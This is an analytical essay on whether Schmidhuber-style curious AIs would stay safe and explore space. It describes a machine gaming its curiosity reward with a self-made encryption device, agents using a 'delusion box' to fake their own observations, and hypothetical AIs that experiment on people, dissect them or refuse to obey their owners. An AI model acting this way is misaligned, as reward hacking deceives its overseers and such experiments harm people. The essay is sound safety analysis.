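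Now suppose that running time also counts, as in the version of Schmidhuber's formula where halving it saves one bit. Trying all the 256-bit keys takes about 2²⁵⁶ steps, which adds about 256 bits under this rule. The key therefore saves a couple of hundred bits. Looks estimates an even smaller saving, though he seems to leave out the bits needed to store the start of the sequence. Either way, the saving is negligible compared with a billion bits.

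| The machine's computing power | Bits before the key | Bits after the key | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited, and time is free | about 300 | about 300 | about 0 |
| Unlimited, but time costs bits | about 560 | about 330 | about 230 |
| Limited, like any real machine's | 1,000,000,000 | about 300 | nearly 1,000,000,000 |

A real machine is in the last row. Even at a billion billion keys per second, the search would take more than 10⁵¹ years, so the machine's compressor will treat the stream as noise until the key arrives. Greater intelligence doesn't help much, because each bit added to the key doubles the search. A superintelligence might find a flaw in one cipher, but then the device could use a better one. The trick works because the machine's computing power is limited, and as Looks observed, Schmidhuber designed the drive specifically for agents with such limits.

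### Does it count as learning?

After decrypting the stream, the machine has a 256-bit key that is useful for nothing else. Most people would not call that learning, but Schmidhuber's definitions do not exclude it. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (Schmidhuber, 2007) describes an agent that is rewarded when data that seemed random turns out to be regular, as the encrypted stream does once the key is revealed.

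His most recent definition fits the trick even better. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, distinguish three kinds of new data. The data may be noise, contain a pattern of its own, or let the system describe what it already knows more briefly. They regard the last kind as the most interesting. An encryption key is an extreme example, since it looks like 256 random bits on its own but shortens the existing record by nearly a billion bits.

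Herrmann and Schmidhuber give a reason why a machine might pass over an encrypted stream that it found by accident. They want a measure of interest that lets a system decide what to study before it spends the effort. They prove that the chance of a further breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one, and they support the result with experiments on three simple kinds of computer. By that rule, a stream that has resisted every attempt at compression is a poor prospect. But a machine that built the encryption device knows that the key is coming, so it has a reason to wait.

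The trick earns reward repeatedly only with some kinds of compressor. Schmidhuber's formula compares how well the old and new compressors do on the same record, which by then includes the key. If a compressor can search the whole record for keys before it starts compressing, solving one puzzle teaches it to solve others like it. The old and new versions then do equally well on the next puzzle, so the reward is zero. A neural network that predicts the record in order reaches the encrypted stream before the key, so it has to store each new key in its weights, and each such change counts as an improvement of nearly a billion bits. A builder could avoid these repeated rewards by choosing a compressor that searches first. The machine might then change the cipher each time, but it would at least be learning something about ciphers.

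Mittal and Gupta's sealed audit would also stop the trick, because knowing the key would not raise the machine's score on a fixed test. Schaul, Pape, Schmidhuber and colleagues split compression progress into a part that depends on the data and a part that depends on learning, partly to measure how interesting data is apart from learning. A builder worried about encryption might instead want to reward only learning that carries over to other data.

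Looks proposed weighting the data so that compressing an encrypted stream would earn no reward, while compressing books or pictures of faces would earn a lot. He argued that people already work like this, since they care far more about faces and personal relations than about arbitrary bits. Anybody with a computer can encrypt a file of ones and decrypt it again, but hardly anyone enjoys it. That is some evidence that compression progress alone does not drive people, which makes human curiosity a weaker guide to what a machine with only this drive would do.

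Yudkowsky doubts that such repairs would last. If a builder forbids one unwanted option, the machine's next best option is often a close variant that the rule doesn't cover. A weighting that favours faces might lead to encrypted pictures of faces. He also warns that the problem may not show up in testing, because a weak machine won't think of the device or won't be able to build it. Science might really be the machine's best available source of reward at that stage, so its builders would see it doing promising research.

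### PowerPlay

Schmidhuber's *POWERPLAY* (2011) describes a system that invents its own problems. The system starts with a program that can solve some tasks and searches for a new task paired with a change to the program. It accepts the pair only if the changed program provably solves the new task and all the earlier ones, while the unchanged program fails on the new task. The system tries pairs in order of how much computing they need, so it tends to find the easiest task it cannot yet do.

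These rules remove the large reward for decrypting a long stream, since PowerPlay doesn't count the bits saved. Decrypting a billion bits counts as one new task, the same as decrypting a hundred. If the program can already decrypt a stream when given the key, decrypting a second stream with its key doesn't count as a new task.

But suppose the task is to decrypt a particular stream without being given the key. The unchanged program fails and a program with the key stored inside it succeeds, so this pair of task and program meets the rules. Memorising a short random string would also meet them, with less computation. PowerPlay might therefore collect trivia instead of keys. Having to keep every old skill limits this somewhat, because a program full of unrelated facts takes more space and more checking. Schmidhuber notes that the growing collection of skills can also help with tasks that people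 set. That is a good reason to build such a system, but it doesn't show that a system left to itself would choose to study galaxies.

### Agents that want only knowledge

A separate line of research studies agents that seek knowledge instead of compression progress. It builds on AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every world that a computer program could simulate, gives more weight to simpler programs, and rules out those that conflict with its observations. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI because it needs unlimited computing power, but researchers can prove theorems about agents of this type.

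In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined giving four kinds of agent a "delusion box", which lets an agent replace its own observations with whatever it likes. They argued that an agent seeking reward would use the box to show itself the highest possible reward, one with a goal in the world would show itself evidence of success, and one seeking accurate predictions would show itself something easy to predict. Only the agent seeking knowledge would have no lasting use for the box, because it would already know what its own program would display and could learn nothing about the world while watching it.

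*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) mathematically describes an agent that seeks observations to which it had assigned a low probability. In a world without chance, this is a sound way to learn because every surprise rules out some of the worlds the agent had thought possible. Orseau proved that in such worlds, for certain ways of weighing the near future against the distant one, the agent eventually does as well at its goal as if it had known the true world from the start.

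In a world with chance, the noisy television problem returns. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, explains that this agent, which he calls entropy-seeking, "gets distracted by noise in the environment". In the software demonstration *AIXIjs* (2017), two agents of this kind were placed in a small grid world with a noise source next to their starting square. Both stopped exploring and watched the noise constantly.

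Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Hutter (2013) fixed the problem in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*. They rewarded the agent for how much an observation changes its beliefs about which world it is in. Once the agent knows that a coin is fair, another toss doesn't change those beliefs. In the grid world, this agent ignored the noise. They proved that it learns to predict the results even of actions it doesn't take, in any world whose probabilities a program can compute. The agent also avoids traps that it knows it could not leave, because it could learn nothing more inside them.

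The proofs depend on technical details. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) contains an example in which only one action can distinguish between two possible worlds. An entropy-seeking agent may fail to take that action if its probabilities do not add up to one, which can happen when some of its candidate worlds might stop producing observations.

The agent of Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter has unlimited computing power, so it would gain at most about 256 bits from the encryption device, the information in the key, and would soon move on. This agent is a better match than Schmidhuber's own formula for his forecast of machines that explore the universe. However, its immunity depends on unlimited computing power, the same assumption that blocked Rayhawk's trick in the first row of the table. A practical version would have to use a limited model to estimate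 how much it had learned, and that estimate could make the key look like an enormous discovery.

### Exploring to death

An agent that wants to know everything also has to consider experiments it might not survive. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that are guaranteed, in any computable world, to eventually perform as well as an agent that knew the rules from the start. It proves that to keep this guarantee, an agent must try everything infinitely often.

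An agent might have a red button that it has never pressed. In one world that fits everything the agent has seen, pressing the button brings a large, permanent reward. In another, it blows the agent up. An agent that never presses the button does badly in the first world, so it cannot have the guarantee. Pressing it once is not enough either, because in a third world the reward comes on the tenth press.

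It follows that every conceivable event eventually either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning the agent can no longer bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, then the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", too limited to destroy itself even if it tried. Cohen and colleagues admit that "incapacitated" doesn't suit every case, since a program that can only play chess cannot destroy itself, yet nobody would call it incapacitated. They also assume that the world is not a "heaven", where the agent would receive nearly the highest possible reward forever and could safely stop exploring. But they add that the result applies to all existing agents with the guarantee even without this assumption.

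The theorem also covers other events. If an agent with the guarantee were able to burn down a city, it would eventually either do so or lose the ability.

Schmidhuber's machine has no such guarantee. If it died, it would lose all the bits it could have saved later, so it would avoid the dangers it knows about, but it could still die in an experiment it wrongly thought was safe. A superintelligence that lasts long enough to fill the galaxy must therefore leave some things untried and rely on theory, simulation or probes whose loss it would survive. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploring to a mentor, such as a person, and aims only to do as well as the mentor. This approach is sensible for a machine among humans, but a machine far smarter than anyone else would have trouble finding a suitable mentor.

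### What a maker of puzzles would need

A machine that satisfied its curiosity with puzzles it made itself would have no reason to be interested in the universe for its own sake. It would have no use for Saturn's rings except as raw material. So Schmidhuber's picture of artificial scientists spreading through the galaxy out of curiosity does not apply to it.

An AI that makes its own puzzles could still use matter and energy for computing. Its reward grows with the number of bits it can record and decode, so a machine with twice as many recorders and decoders would get about twice as much reward per second, and it would get reward for longer if it kept itself running. This kind of curiosity could therefore still send AIs into space, but for the reason Schmidhuber gave in 2023, that most physical resources are there. An artificial astronomer has a reason to visit a particular star, because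 that star may differ from the others, whereas the puzzle maker needs only matter and energy and would take whatever was easiest to reach.

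## Would a curious AI lose interest in humans, and would its interest be safer?

A machine that studied the real world instead of making its own puzzles would have plenty to study nearby, because it would start out on a planet full of life, among the people who built it. Schmidhuber expects AIs to study life and people first. Under premise 2, they then lose interest and turn their attention to one another. He thinks people will be safe both while AIs are interested in them and afterward.

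### Fascination, then boredom

In the Berlin interview that The Hindu published in 2017, Schmidhuber said that AIs would be "super interested in us" as long as they did not understand life and civilisation. In the long run, he said, they would be much more interested in other AIs and have little or nothing to do with humans.

He gave a fuller account in 2018, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Juergen Schmidhuber*. He said AIs will at first be fascinated by life and by their own origins in human civilisation, and will want to understand these completely, along with the physical laws behind them. "Once they understand it, they lose interest", he said, as anybody does with things they understand. Other AIs will then be their most interesting sources of information. He concluded that "at least in the long run" people would have a sort of "protection through lack of interest".

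Schmidhuber addressed the short run in an interview that the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk released in January 2025. According to the episode description in Metacast's *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025), he argues that superintelligent AI scientists will be fascinated by their origins and "motivated to protect life rather than harm it". The summary in getAbstract's *Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2025) attributes this fascination to the rich, partly understood data that living things offer.

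On this account, people are safe at first because the machines find them interesting, and later because the machines no longer do. The two claims are consistent, but each needs a separate argument. If interest restrains the machines, the restraint disappears when they get bored. If people are safe because the machines ignore them, the early period of intense attention is worrying.

### Does the subject run out?

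Schmidhuber says AIs will lose interest once they understand life completely. By his own theory, they will probably never get that far, but they can get bored anyway.

About 130 million babies are born each year, and each brings data that no machine has recorded. But the machine is rewarded for compression progress, which new data often don't bring. A face that differs only slightly from the typical face adds some bits to the record but doesn't improve the compressor. Much of a society's unpredictability is similar. A missed train can lead to a marriage, and people who hear a forecast may change their behaviour because of it. A machine might have learned all this and still be unable to predict who will marry whom, and watching people would then bring it no more reward than watching coin tosses. These limits on prediction ensure that nobody will ever fully compress human life, but they don't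 make it interesting to the machine.

Art is a better reason to expect lasting interest. A new musical style contains patterns that no machine could have learned before, because they did not exist. As long as people keep inventing things, they keep producing new patterns to learn. A superintelligence might learn how new styles usually grow out of old ones, though, and learning each new style would then save it fewer bits. History is a more limited subject, but most of the evidence is lost or buried, so working out what happened could take a long time.

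A machine also has no way of knowing that it has finished, because mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find the shortest description of whatever data it is given. Schmidhuber told Fridman that the apparent randomness in physics might come from a short program that nobody has found yet, as the digits of pi do. Until someone proves otherwise, he said, "we are, as scientists, compelled to look further for that shortest program". A machine that took this attitude to people would never finish studying them.

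The AI would stop studying people once it could learn more from something else with the same effort, since Schmidhuber's controller chooses whatever takes the least effort to learn. Suppose that, early on, an hour of computing spent on people saves 1,000 bits, while an hour spent on other AIs, which are still few and simple, saves 100. A century later, the easy discoveries about people are gone and an hour saves only 10 bits, while the other AIs have become numerous and strange and an hour saves 500. The machine will then switch to the AIs, even if studying people could still save a trillion bits.

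Herrmann and Schmidhuber found that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one, which also suggests that a machine would give up long before it had understood everything. A slightly changed version of premise 2 is therefore plausible, in which AIs will turn away from people when something else offers more progress for the same effort, whether or not they have understood people by then.

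Other AIs will offer more progress only if they are varied. A machine would find an exact copy of itself extremely dull, since it could describe the copy as "the same as me". Schmidhuber expects variety, and in the Fridman interview he imagined trillions of different types of AI competing in niches that quickly appear and disappear.

But if AIs varied in their interests, they would not all get bored with humans at once. If one AI in a million found people the most rewarding subject, a trillion AIs would include a million that studied people, or about one for every 8,000 humans. Even if Schmidhuber is right that the typical AI will ignore people, superintelligences would still be observing them closely, and human safety would depend on what that minority did.

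### Musk's opposite conclusion

Elon Musk starts from nearly the same premise as Schmidhuber, that a superintelligence should be curious, but concludes that it would want to keep humans. In July 2023, he said he planned to make the models of xAI, the AI company he founded that year, "maximally curious" (Fortune, 2023). He said an AI trying to understand the universe would be "pro-humanity" because humanity is much more interesting than its absence. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, because someone would then have to decide whose morality to use.

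Schmidhuber compares people with other AIs, which he expects to be more interesting. Musk compares people with lifeless rock, and often says that Earth is more interesting than Mars. They could both be right. An AI choosing what to study next would compare people with other AIs, but when deciding whether to wipe people out, it would compare them with whatever it could put in their place. So an AI that had lost interest in people might still have a slight reason to keep them.

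Musk made the argument in more detail in February 2026 on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Patel objected that people may be more interesting than rocks but are less interesting than what an AI could turn them into. Musk replied that by eliminating humanity, an AI would gain very few extra robots, all identical to the ones it already had, and would lose all the information about how humanity might have developed. This fits the theory of compression progress well, since one more identical robot would not help the AI compress its data any further.

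The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026) why the AI would not make its robots different from each other. It could, but it could build them from other matter, so this doesn't show that it would gain much by using humans as material. His broader criticism is harder to answer. Musk shows at most that keeping people is better than replacing them with rocks or identical robots. An AI that wanted to maximise what it learned would consider every option, and Mowshowitz doubts that leaving humans alone to see what happens would be the best one.

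Musk told Patel that these things are "only probabilities", that the AI might not stick to its mission, and that humans would not control something vastly more intelligent than they are.

Musk's latest remarks differ on whether a more advanced intelligence would find humans interesting. In an interview broadcast in October 2026, he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that a curious AI would regard human civilisation as a valuable sample of evolution. According to the Chinese translation in 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he expected it to watch people from a distance, as people watch chimpanzees in a nature reserve. In an interview released that December, Tablet magazine asked him why aliens had not made contact. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026), he suggested that they might find humans too primitive, like people in a boat who pass an island of chimpanzees,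 take one look and sail on. This second comparison is much closer to Schmidhuber's view than to Musk's own, because it's hard to see why a superintelligence would stay fascinated by people if aliens would not even stop.

He also gave Tablet a reason for keeping people that is unrelated to curiosity. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026), he argued that humans have shown they can cope with Earth's environment and could serve as a safeguard if digital minds turned out to be vulnerable.

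### What an interested scientist might do

Psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied to Musk's original proposal within days in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He noted that fruit flies fascinate plenty of scientists, yet "this rarely ends well" for the insects.

Alexander argued that an AI could find people interesting without wanting them to flourish. It might find suffering more interesting, let half of humanity flourish while making the other half suffer as a control group, or keep people in tanks and poke them. Even if it began by studying human happiness, it would eventually learn enough and move on. He pointed out that scientists have sometimes built colonies of very contented rats, learned what they wanted to know, and gone back to measuring how long rats struggle before they drown.

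The control group is the most serious of these possibilities, because a curious machine would have a good reason to want one. Suppose it wanted to know whether schooling makes people richer. It could watch for decades and still be unsure, because rich parents tend to keep their children in school longer. If it picked half the children in a country at random and shut them out of school, it would know within a generation. Human researchers rarely do such things, largely because they care about the children and because other people would stop them, but Schmidhuber's formula includes nothing about the children's welfare.

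Schmidhuber himself said in a 2017 interview that a curious robot will learn everything it can if nobody stops it, and will sooner or later carry out complicated experiments. The Hungarian digest *Az intelligens robotokat lenyűgözi majd az élet* ("Intelligent robots will be fascinated by life", 2017) summarises the interview.

Alexander also doubts that an AI would need to keep human society intact to study it. It might do better to dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles and simulate the rest. The simulations could be as crude as the citizens in a city-building computer game if that took fewer resources. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everybody, destroy the originals as an inconvenience, run its simulations, get bored with them too, and take Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

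Some of the objections apply only to other kinds of curiosity. Alexander imagines an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system and therefore empties it, because an empty one is easy to know completely. Mowshowitz similarly notes that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". Both dangers are real for a machine rewarded for how much of the world it can predict. But Schmidhuber's machine would gain nothing from either trick, because it is rewarded for improving its predictions, and in an empty solar system it would have nothing left to learn. The difference matters in practice because, as Alexander argues, developers who reward an AI for curious-looking behaviour can't tell which kind of curiosity it has learned, since any kind might lead it to send probes to the moons of Neptune during training.

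Giving the machine a more human kind of curiosity would not solve the problem either. The LessWrong post *maximal curiousity is not useful* argues that people are far more curious about gossip than about the electrons in a carbon atom and, judging by their fiction, prefer conflict to harmony. A superintelligence with the same tastes might leave poverty and disease in place to see how people cope. It might also stop ageing for only some people, to observe a society with an immortal elite.

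### How people treat the animals they study

Since Jane Goodall went to Gombe in Tanzania in 1960, researchers have studied chimpanzees there by watching them in the forest. This is close to the future Musk described to Isaacson. But even at Gombe, the researchers fed the chimpanzees bananas to bring them within view, and the animals fought more around the food. Laboratories use tens of millions of mice and rats a year and kill most of them afterward.

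Scientists have sometimes preserved only a sample of what interested them. After doctors wiped out smallpox, two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, kept frozen stocks of the virus for research. Collectors have even hastened extinctions. In 1844, hunters on the Icelandic island of Eldey killed the last known breeding pair of great auks for a dealer who wanted specimens. By then, collectors wanted the birds more because they were rare.

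Chimpanzees fare better than mice partly because they are rarer and because many questions about them concern life in the wild. Human sympathy also helps them, and has led several countries to ban or restrict experiments on apes. A machine that was only curious would have no sympathy. It might still consider civilisation irreplaceable, since there is only one, but there are eight billion people, and it might consider each of them about as replaceable as a laboratory mouse.

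### Would it be better to watch?

The best reply to Alexander is that undisturbed subjects often give better data. Animals behave differently in cages, and so do people who know they are being watched. A machine that wanted to know how civilisations develop would learn little from people in tanks. It also can't predict every question it will want to ask, so it might lose answers it would later want if it destroyed its only example of a civilisation. Schmidhuber's controller adds up its expected reward over the rest of its life, so it would take that loss into account if it foresaw it.

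Being able to simulate people would not necessarily make real people dispensable, as Alexander assumes it would. A simulation can show a machine the consequences of what it already knows, but it cannot supply facts about people that the machine has not yet discovered. The machine would need to compare the simulation with real people to check it. Good simulations could also spare people from harmful experiments, just as computer models have replaced some tests on animals. Real people would become dispensable only when the simulations were so good that checking them taught the machine almost nothing, and by then it would be bored with people anyway.

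These are good reasons for a curious AI to preserve civilisation, but they protect individuals less. The machine could leave nearly everybody undisturbed and still take the few thousand people Alexander imagines it dissecting. About 60 million people die every year, so a few thousand more would hardly affect the data. An AI that wanted to observe natural behaviour would also have a reason not to help. Biologists who film a lion hunting don't usually rescue the zebra, and a superintelligence that wanted to study how societies survive epidemics would not hand out a cure.

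### Which stage is riskier?

An AI that is fascinated by people is probably more dangerous to them than one that is bored by them. The fascinated AI is rewarded for discovering how people behave in conditions they would never choose, while the bored one gains nothing from studying them. The bored AI might still want the land and energy people use, but so might the fascinated one, since it needs computers for its research. The fascinated AI has an extra reason for restraint, because dead people produce no new data, but it could keep only a small population alive for this purpose. The fascinated stage also comes first, while the machines are still on Earth, so people would have to survive it before they could benefit from the AI losing interest.

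Fascination with humans would be safer than boredom if most of what a superintelligence wanted to know required a whole functioning civilisation. Its fascination would then protect billions of people until it got bored. Musk is relying on something like this. But nobody knows what a superintelligence would want to know, and Alexander points out that making curiosity an AI's overriding goal is hard to undo. The owner of an AI that follows orders can tell it to be curious and then tell it to stop if it starts cutting people open, but an AI that is curious above all else has no reason to obey.

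Neither fascination nor boredom makes human welfare part of the AI's goal, so any concern for people would have to come from somewhere else. In the Tablet interview, Musk proposed also giving AI the goal of maximising the freedom of action of humanity as a whole, according to the Chinese translation in another article from 虎嗅网, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). Unlike "understand the universe", that goal refers to people directly.

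In the interview with The Hindu, Schmidhuber suggested teaching machines values the way parents teach children. Parents let children explore the world, he said, but punish them when they burn ants with a lens. In this example the child is curious, but the concern for the ants comes from the parents. He admitted that nobody can prove such a pupil will always do the right thing, "especially if they are smarter than the parents".

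## Would a curious AI go to space?

An AI that had lost interest in people could ignore them without leaving Earth. Schmidhuber uses premises 3 and 4 to argue that AIs will go to space because most matter and energy is there, in places where machines fare better than humans.

### How much is out there

The Sun shines equally in all directions. At Earth's distance d, about 150 million kilometres, its light has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth, with a radius R of 6,371 kilometres, blocks a disc of area πR², so it catches the fraction

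πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. That small share is still some 9,000 times the power that humanity uses. Schmidhuber was slightly wrong when he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that "the rest of the solar system gets 2 billion times more". All eight planets together catch only about four parts in a billion, and nearly all the rest streams past them toward the stars. To use it, machines would have to build a Dyson swarm, a large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun.

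Collectors need matter, and here the inventory is less simple.

| Place | Mass (Earth = 1) | Strength of sunlight (Earth = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid belt | 0.0004 | 0.14 |
| Moon | 0.012 | 1 |
| Mercury | 0.055 | 6.7 |
| Mars | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Venus | 0.82 | 1.9 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 318 | 0.04 |
| Sun | 333,000 | – |

As Schmidhuber says, almost all matter is off Earth, but in the solar system 99.9 percent of the mass is in the Sun and most of the rest is in Jupiter. Both are mainly hydrogen and helium, with no surface to build on. Earth holds half of the rock and metal between the Sun and Jupiter. The asteroid belt, where Schmidhuber usually imagines robot factories, has about 1/2,500 of Earth's mass.

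The belt's material is, however, easy to lift. Lifting a kilogram clear of Earth's gravity takes 62 million joules, about 500 times as much as lifting it clear of Ceres, the largest body in the belt. The belt also weighs about two million times as much as all the buildings, roads and machines in the world. If machines turned it into solar collectors weighing one kilogram per square metre and placed them at Earth's distance from the Sun, they would catch nearly 1 percent of the Sun's output, or 19 million times what Earth receives. A machine that seeks energy therefore has an overwhelming reason to look beyond Earth, but a need for rock alone would not give it such a reason until it had used a great deal of the planet.

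Schmidhuber has recently changed his proposed starting point. In a July 2026 podcast interview, StationLM's *AI Pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2026), he said that a civilisation of self-replicating machines could work on the Moon "but maybe more likely first on Mercury". Mercury is a better choice than the asteroid belt because it has nearly 140 times the mass and a solar panel there produces almost fifty times as much power. But Mercury is hard to reach, because a spacecraft falling toward the Sun picks up speed that it must then lose. The European and Japanese probe BepiColombo left Earth in October 2018 and flew past planets nine times to slow down, with arrival planned for November 2026.

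### Machines in a vacuum

A robot needs no air, food or water, and it can switch itself off for a ten-year journey. An AI could also travel without a vehicle, by sending a copy of its software by radio to a distant computer. Engineers have already used radio to change software on a spacecraft 24 billion kilometres away. NASA's Voyager 1 began sending back unreadable data in November 2023 because a memory chip had failed, and five months later they moved the affected code to another part of its memory. Their command took 22 and a half hours to arrive.

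Robot bodies are a bigger difficulty, as Schmidhuber said in the July interview. Computing gets cheaper quickly, but he guessed that today's walking robots are only about three times better than those of 25 years ago. He recalled a baby-like robot that invented its own experiments. After three of them, a tendon in one finger broke and a technician had to fix it, but a robot on Mercury would have no technician to repair it.

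He also said in that interview that it takes "an entire civilization" to build an AI, including the video gamers who made faster chips profitable and the farmers who fed them. Machines in space would not need farmers, but they would need their own mines, refineries and chip factories. Jack Clark, who writes a newsletter on AI research, described a plan to build such an industry on the Moon in stages. Robots would first use local materials to make machines of about eighteenth-century quality, then work up to modern ones. The planners think this would take a few decades. Landing the first 12 to 41 tonnes of equipment would cost between $1.5 billion and $4.2 billion at list prices. Nobody has tried even the first stage yet, and the hardest products, such as chips, come last.

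### Data centres in orbit

Companies are already trying to move computing into space, though only as far as Earth orbit. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite the size of a small refrigerator carrying one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI. The next month it reported training a small language model on board. Murphy reports in *Forecast 2050* that investors have since put $170 million into the company at a valuation of $1.1 billion. Google plans to launch two test satellites carrying its own AI chips by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites to serve as data centres. A week later its chief executive, Elon Musk, forecast that within five years there would be more AI capacity in orbit than on Earth (Ma, 2026, *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth*). Musk and Starcloud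 both stand to profit from computing in orbit, and Starcloud's satellite carried one H100, while a large data centre has hundreds of thousands of chips.

Musk's reason is that electricity and cooling limit AI on Earth. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reports that he hopes his Starship rocket will cut the cost of launching a kilogram from several thousand dollars to a few tens. As a rough calculation, if a satellite generates 100 watts per kilogram of its total weight, which is optimistic, each kilogram produces about 4,400 kilowatt-hours over five years, worth about $350 at eight cents each. The electricity would cover the launch only if launching cost less than that. Today's prices are about ten times that amount, while Musk's hoped-for price would make launch a minor expense. The calculation leaves out repairs, which are much easier on the ground.

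Getting rid of heat is harder in orbit than on Earth because there is no air or water to carry it away, so a satellite can only radiate it. A square metre of radiator at 27°C gives off about 400 watts from each face. The main radiators of the International Space Station shed about 70 kilowatts, less than the 120 or so produced by a single cabinet of 72 recent Nvidia chips. A one-gigawatt data centre in orbit would need more than a square kilometre of radiators. It would also need about three square kilometres of solar panels, so the radiators add to the cost but don't make the project impossible.

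These plans support premise 4 in one respect. The companies want energy, as Schmidhuber's growing AIs would, and this has led humans to consider moving into orbit well before anyone has built a superintelligence. But the satellites will fly a few hundred to a couple of thousand kilometres up and use chips and replacement parts from Earth. They belong to the start-up phase, when AIs still depend on industry on Earth.

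### Which way does curiosity point?

An AI that wants to grow has a reason to go to space, because growth needs energy. A machine that wants only compression progress has more choices, since it can get new data without travelling. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile collects about 20 terabytes of images a night. NASA's New Horizons probe flew for nine and a half years to reach Pluto and then took 15 months to send home about 6 gigabytes. (At that rate, sending a one-terabyte AI would take some 200 years, so AIs that travel by radio will need much better transmitters.) Yet New Horizons found glaciers of nitrogen ice, which no telescope on Earth could have seen. A curious machine would probably observe from home, like astronomers, until it expected to learn more from a visit for the same effort.

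Even a machine that needed better telescopes would not have to travel to other stars. The Sun's gravity bends light, so a telescope at about 550 times Earth's distance from the Sun could use the Sun as a lens and, in principle, map the surface of a planet orbiting another star. That distance is about three light-days, while the nearest other star is more than four light-years away.

A curious AI would also benefit from thinking faster, which favours keeping its hardware close together. To an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person, the 42 milliseconds a signal takes to cross Earth's diameter would feel like 12 hours. A message from Earth would take at least 14 minutes to reach the asteroid belt, which would feel like about 27 years, and over four years to reach the nearest star, which would feel like over four million. Such an AI could not think as a single mind across the solar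 system. It could send out probes or copies of itself, but it might keep most of its computing in one place, preferably one with plenty of sunlight.

Distant probes would still be worth sending, because Schmidhuber's formula gives late reward the same weight as early reward. A machine that expected to last a million years would have reason to send a probe that reported back after ten thousand. If it sent a one-tonne probe to each of 100 billion stars in the Milky Way, the probes would together weigh about as much as an asteroid four kilometres across. So curiosity gives a long-lived machine a good reason to explore the galaxy, but exploring would use very little of the galaxy's material. Machines would build trillions of factories and transform the galaxy only if they also wanted to grow, or wanted ever more computing for its own sake.

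### Minds that stay small

Martin Rees, Britain's former Astronomer Royal, agrees with much of premise 3. In *On the Future* (2018) he argues that electronic minds would not need an atmosphere and might prefer weightlessness, which would let them build large, light structures. But he doubts that they would be expansionist, because machines that design their successors need not pass on the aggression that natural selection favoured in our ancestors. Some could lead quiet, contemplative lives that nobody would ever detect.

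The futurist John Smart goes further in *The Transcension Hypothesis* (2012). He argues that advanced civilisations move into "inner space", doing more with less space, time, energy and matter, until they live in something like a black hole, which he considers an ideal computer. He extrapolates from a long trend in which the most complex things have become smaller and denser, from galaxies to planets to brains to chips. He thinks a civilisation that kept expanding through ordinary space would be a rare failure of development, like an embryo that went wrong. His theory at least predicts that the radio leakage of young civilisations should reliably stop as they mature. But the trend from brains to chips is not evidence that anyone can compute inside a black hole or get the answers out.

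Marcus Hutter, who proposed the ideal agent AIXI and was once a postdoctoral researcher under Schmidhuber, treats both inward and outward intelligence explosions as possible in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes an ever more efficient computer. People outside soon can't follow what happens in it, but it doesn't need their land. In an outward explosion, machines of fixed efficiency take over more and more matter. Hutter expects the people outside to compete with the machines for resources and have little option but to flee, until the expansion becomes too fast to escape. Unlike the expansion Schmidhuber describes, which takes the machines away from people, Hutter's outward explosion begins where people are.

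Machines that turn inward would also eventually reach a limit on efficiency. Erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Colder computers could lower this minimum, and computers that avoid erasing bits could in theory get around it, but an ordinary computer that has reached it can do more only by using more energy. Some machines would then want the Sun's energy. Rees and Smart also need nearly every machine to stay small, or the few that grow will outnumber the rest. A ban that all machines enforced on each other might prevent this, but the trillions of competing AIs that Schmidhuber expects would find it hard to maintain such a ban.

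### The silent sky

If curious machines spread through space, another civilisation's machines should have reached us already. Scientific American describes this puzzle, which the physicist Enrico Fermi made famous. An advanced civilisation could have visited every corner of the Milky Way in far less time than the galaxy has existed, yet we see none.

Schmidhuber's timetable makes the puzzle worse. Crossing the galaxy in 300,000 years requires an average of a quarter of the speed of light, including stops. If the AIs travel ten light-years at a time and build a new launch site at each stop, the crossing takes 7,500 hops. At half the speed of light, they would spend 150,000 years flying, which leaves 20 years to build each site from local rock. This breaks no law of physics. A one-tonne probe at that speed has about as much kinetic energy as humanity uses in eight days, though a real engine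 would need far more energy, and the probe must also brake and survive collisions with dust. But the fastest spacecraft so far, the Parker Solar Probe, has reached less than a tenth of one percent of the speed of light, and 20 years is shorter than the few decades Moon planners expect to need, even with initial help from Earth. A few hundred thousand years is therefore close to the shortest possible time, and several million years is a safer guess.

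The puzzle remains at almost any speed. Even at Voyager 1's 17 kilometres per second, the crossing would take 1.3 billion years, about a tenth of the galaxy's age.

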